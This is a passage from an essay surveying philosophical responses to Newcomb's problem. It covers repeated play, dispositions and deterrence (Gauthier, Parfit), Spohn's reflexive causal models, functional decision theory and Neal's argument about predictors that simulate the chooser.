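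Repetition doesn't help if the predictor reads the agent's reasoning in each round and ignores what happened before. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, cites Roy Sorensen's observation about a version in which the predictor is a replica of the agent and the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Any fixed number of rounds still leads both players to the low payoff. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so cooperating in the round before it can't earn cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The copying predictor avoids this result only because he doesn't reason about the last round.

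Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, considered repeated play but, according to Neal, thought it contrary to the spirit of the problem. This is a fair judgement if the problem is meant to separate EDT from CDT, because choices in repeated play affect later forecasts, so both rules recommend taking one box. People who took one box while expecting more rounds may have been protecting their future winnings, so their record is weak evidence of what they would do in a single round.

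Weber gives the agent a different kind of causal reason to take one box. In his game, the agent thinks there is a probability p that the predictor can see the choice before settling what is in the closed box. One-boxing then gains p × $1 million and costs $1,000, so the agent should take one box if p is at least 0.001. The predictor knows p and can work out the choice from it, so he is always right without any record of past behaviour. Weber regards this as resolving the paradox, but Nozick's predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Neal requires participants to set aside any doubt about that, though real participants might find it hard to be 99.9% sure.

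Weber also applies the problem to economic policy, with an example from the philosopher John Broome. A government would most like to expand the money supply when nobody expects it, because that raises employment. If people expect it, expanding causes inflation, but not expanding causes a recession, which is worse. The government therefore does better by expanding, whatever people expect. People can work this out, so they expect the expansion, and it causes inflation. The government would prefer to this an outcome with no expansion and no expectation of one, but to get it, the government has to bind itself in advance, as Ben does with his pill.

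### Why one-boxers end up rich

One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper replied that the predictor rewards predicted irrationality. Most two-boxers had to choose between $1,000 and nothing, and took the $1,000. Most one-boxers took $1 million when they could have had $1,001,000.

Yudkowsky answers that Newcomb's predictor cares only about what people will choose, not how they reason. He contrasts this with a superintelligence that will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order. It monitors your thoughts, so picking the right box for any other reason won't save her. You would be wise to change how you choose if you could, but that doesn't make alphabetical order a rational method. Newcomb's predictor treats everyone he expects to take one box alike, including someone who picks it because its label comes first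 in the alphabet. Yudkowsky thinks that when only decisions matter, an agent who predictably does worse than others has a defective rule.

This answers the complaint that the predictor is biased against followers of CDT, but it doesn't show that the decision itself earns the million. The predictor pays for the decision he expects, so someone who takes one box gets nothing if he forecast two-boxing, and someone who takes both gets everything if he forecast one-boxing. If the predictor is never wrong, no one is in either position. If he is 90% accurate, one person in ten is, and what they receive shows that the million depends on the forecast rather than the decision.

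Two-boxers can use that difference to explain what they envy about one-boxers. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. Rachel wishes she had had Irene's disposition when the predictor examined her, but had still taken both boxes. In *Why one-box?*, the defender of two-boxing similarly credits a decision only with the winnings it causes. By that measure, taking both boxes is always better by $1,000, while the million depends on what kind of agent you were earlier. A one-boxer can object that judging decisions this way already assumes CDT.

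Viger and colleagues reject the idea that rational people should accept being poor. They argue that if a situation richly rewards acts that are irrational by CDT's standard, it is rational to perform them. They quote the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a rational agent would not adopt a policy likely to miss the greatest advantage. But Ben can accept this claim about policies and still ask what to do once the box is closed.

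Neal describes an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes a single forecast for a whole town, based on what most of its people would do. Participants know that 80% of the town would choose the same way, but not which way. If you consider yourself typical, your choice is evidence of what the majority would do, so under EDT one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But either everyone in town finds the million or no one does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than their one-boxing neighbours.

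A one-boxer can restore the argument by adding a second town. Suppose 100 people play in each, with 80 one-boxers in the first town and 20 in the second:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| First town (closed boxes full) | 80 people, $1,000,000 each | 20 people, $1,001,000 each |
| Second town (closed boxes empty) | 20 people, $0 each | 80 people, $1,000 each |
| Average over both towns | $800,000 | $201,000 |

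One-boxers are much richer on average, but only because more of them live in the first town. These averages don't settle whether you should one-box. Neal thinks a comparison across groups gives you no reason to copy the richer people when you can't choose your group. A follower of EDT who doesn't know which town she is in will reply that her choice is informative precisely because she doesn't know.

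### Acting on a useful disposition

David Gauthier tried to connect the rationality of an act with the rationality of a disposition to do it. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) describes his argument as being about cases where it pays to intend an act but not to carry it out. In nuclear deterrence, for example, a government may prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would bring no benefit if the attack came anyway. Gauthier held that the intention is rational because it pays, and that an act is rational if it is rational to intend it. By the same reasoning, if Ben was right to make himself a one-boxer, he is right to take one box.

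Parfit (2001) discusses an early version of Gauthier's view, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better. Parfit objects that it could be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. For example, it might be in your interests to become someone who ignores threats, since people would then have less reason to threaten you. But suppose someone who always carries out his threats says he will blow you both up unless you give him a coconut. Gauthier's early view implies that it would be rational to refuse, although refusing would kill you.

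Parfit also points out that different dispositions can be in your interests at different times. This is a particular difficulty in Newcomb's problem, where a tendency to take one box benefits you until the predictor makes his forecast and costs you $1,000 afterwards. The early view could justify Ben in taking one box after the pill, but it offers no reason to anyone who first hears of the boxes too late to acquire the disposition.

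### Treating the decision as something that began earlier

Spohn's *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2011) argues that even causal decision theorists should take one box. The usual causal model of Newcomb's problem includes the effects of the act but not its causes. Spohn's "reflexive" models add the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead to the act. If these also influence the predictor, an agent can compare the expected payoffs of being decided on one box and being decided on both. With a 90% accurate predictor, these are again $900,000 and $101,000, and the difference is due to causal influence.

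Spohn applies the same method to the toxin puzzle, in which someone offers you a large reward for intending to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin later. You receive the reward before it is time to drink, so by then you seem to have no reason to drink the toxin. If you foresee this, you may be unable to form the intention. Spohn argues that drinking the toxin can be rational.

For Spohn's argument to work in Newcomb's problem, your decision has to exist before the forecast, even if you first think about the boxes afterwards. Viger and colleagues explain why he can't appeal to some earlier cause of the decision. If you noticed an intention that had already influenced the predictor, that intention would screen off your act from the forecast, as in the tickle defence. Spohn therefore says that you were decided on one box all along, "simply by being rational". He concedes that being committed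 to something you have never considered "sounds strange", and that this may be the weak part of his account.

Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. Even if we accept Spohn's early decision, comparing the two states shows only which one you would have been better off in when the predictor examined you. Two-boxers agree that it was the state of being decided on one box, but they deny that you can still choose that state. Saying that the agent is decided "by being rational" helps only if we already know that one-boxing is rational.

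Viger and colleagues try to remove the strangeness by treating a decision as a long process. A rational person's beliefs, desires and intentions have to cohere over time, so her final choice comes from the same psychology the predictor examined. They compare the decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, but a swing that won't end in a good follow-through won't hit the ball well. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that she should stop her swing as soon as she has hit the ball, because stopping can no longer affect the shot. If she plans her swings that way, she will keep hitting bad shots.

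The comparison explains why you can't reliably get $1,001,000 by planning to deceive the predictor, but it is less helpful to someone who has made no plan. Coherence in itself doesn't favour one-boxing either. A person who has always accepted CDT and takes both boxes is coherent, and by this standard it would be odd for her to take one box at the last moment. Viger and colleagues can say she would have been better off with a different psychology, but that is again a point about what kind of person to be.

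Viger and colleagues also disagree with David Lewis about what would have happened if a one-boxer who won the million had taken both boxes. Lewis would keep the past as it was and imagine a small change just before the choice, so the box would still have been full and she would have won $1,001,000. Viger and colleagues say that a rational person could have chosen differently only if her earlier psychology had been different, in which case the predictor would have noticed and she would have won $1,000. They borrow a dilemma from the philosopher Terence Horgan, in which the imagined change either affects the forecast too or makes the predictor wrong, contrary to his record. But his record covers only the choices people actually make, so he can be right about 99% of them even if he would have been wrong had somebody acted out of character.

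In another of Viger and colleagues' examples, you may take the million and go home, or first lift the lid on the $1,000. Lifting the lid triggers a trap door that drops the million out of reach 99% of the time. They expect few two-boxers to lift it, and they think Newcomb's problem is much closer to this game than two-boxers admit. A follower of CDT would leave the lid alone because lifting it causes the loss. The two sides disagree about whether taking the $1,000 from Newcomb's predictor is relevantly similar to lifting the lid.

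### One rule before and after the forecast

Ben needs a pill because his decision rule requires him to take both boxes once the forecast is over. Yudkowsky and the researcher Nate Soares designed FDT so that an agent would not need one. An FDT agent takes one box because the forecast depends on its decision procedure, whether the predictor modelled that procedure yesterday or will model it tomorrow. In Newcomb's Soda, the procedure does not affect which soda the agent drank, so the agent eats vanilla, like Yudkowsky's friends.

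*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also reaches one-boxing by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model. Such approaches avoid placing the decision in the past by including a link between the choice and the forecast that CDT leaves out. A causal theorist will therefore ask why that link should guide action when the evidence that guides EDT in the soda case should not.

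The main objection to FDT is easiest to see when both boxes are transparent. An FDT agent that sees the million still leaves the $1,000 behind, though it can see that taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more. FDT's defenders say that agents who would take the extra money rarely see the million. Viger and colleagues likewise defend one-boxing here as the strategy that makes a full box most likely. A critic can accept this and repeat Parfit's point that a good policy may require a bad act. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* raises this objection against both Yudkowsky and Gauthier, arguing that an agent can be rewarded for a disposition without the resulting acts becoming any more reasonable.

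FDT also requires the agent to know something about the predictor's method, which his record doesn't reveal. The agent should take one box if the predictor has modelled its decision procedure, but both if he relies only on its age and height. The answer is less clear if he has surveyed other people, because some of them may reason as the agent does.

### When the forecast comes from a simulation

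Neal thinks categories can explain a moderately accurate predictor but not one who is right 9,999 times out of 10,000. A participant's choice may depend on whether she recalls a certain memory or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts in detail, along with the room she sits in.

Nobody can do this now, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. Neal thinks it is probably possible in principle to build a conscious simulation that closely resembles a person, but that some people's simulations would still quite often choose differently from the originals. He sets this doubt aside to see what would follow. (A program running on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, but Neal doesn't assume that the right choice for it would be the right choice for a human.)

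Lewis suggested in 1979 that the predictor could make a replica of you and see what it does. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed this method without noticing how it affects the person choosing. If the replica has the same thoughts as the real person, you can't tell from your own thoughts which of the two you are.

Suppose you think that you are equally likely to be either, and that you want the real participant to get the money in both cases. If you are real, taking one box instead of two costs $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice determines what the predictor will put in the closed box, so taking one box gains the real participant $1 million. CDT therefore favours one-boxing by:

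½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

This figure doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. EDT favours one-boxing by R × $999,000, which is about twice as much when R is close to 1, because it also counts the other participant's probable choice as good news. The two rules agree, so a near-perfect predictor of this kind can't be used to test them. Neal adds that people who find one-boxing obvious when the predictor almost never fails may be right about that case but shouldn't apply that intuition to a predictor who uses categories.

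One could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since participants are supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Neal accepts this as a possible reading, but says that it rules out a Newcomb problem with near-perfect predictions.

If the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, the participant does best by randomising. If only one simulation takes both boxes, the prediction doesn't change, while the real participant gains $1,000 by taking both. Taking one box with a probability of about 99.98% is optimal and raises the expected payoff by eight cents over always taking one box. Neal uses this small gain to show that one shouldn't treat the real and simulated participants as a single person who must always make the same choice.

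His argument assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work and not on what they are made of. If that is right, a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. Others think such a simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. If they are right, you would know from your own experience that you were not a simulation. Neal thinks you should then take both boxes, as you should when the predictor uses categories.

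However, the argument works even if you aren't sure of functionalism. Under CDT, one-boxing is better whenever your probability of being the simulation is above about 0.1%. If you give functionalism only a 1% chance, and so think there is about a 0.5% chance that you are the simulation, the expected value of one-boxing is still about $4,000 higher.

The simulation also has to care what happens to the real participant, because it will probably cease to exist soon after choosing. If it cared only about itself, you should choose as though you were real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal considers such indifference bizarre in someone who thinks almost exactly like the real participant and may be that person. If you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, CDT recommends taking one box as long as you, as the simulation, would value the real participant's money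 more than a thousandth as much as your own.
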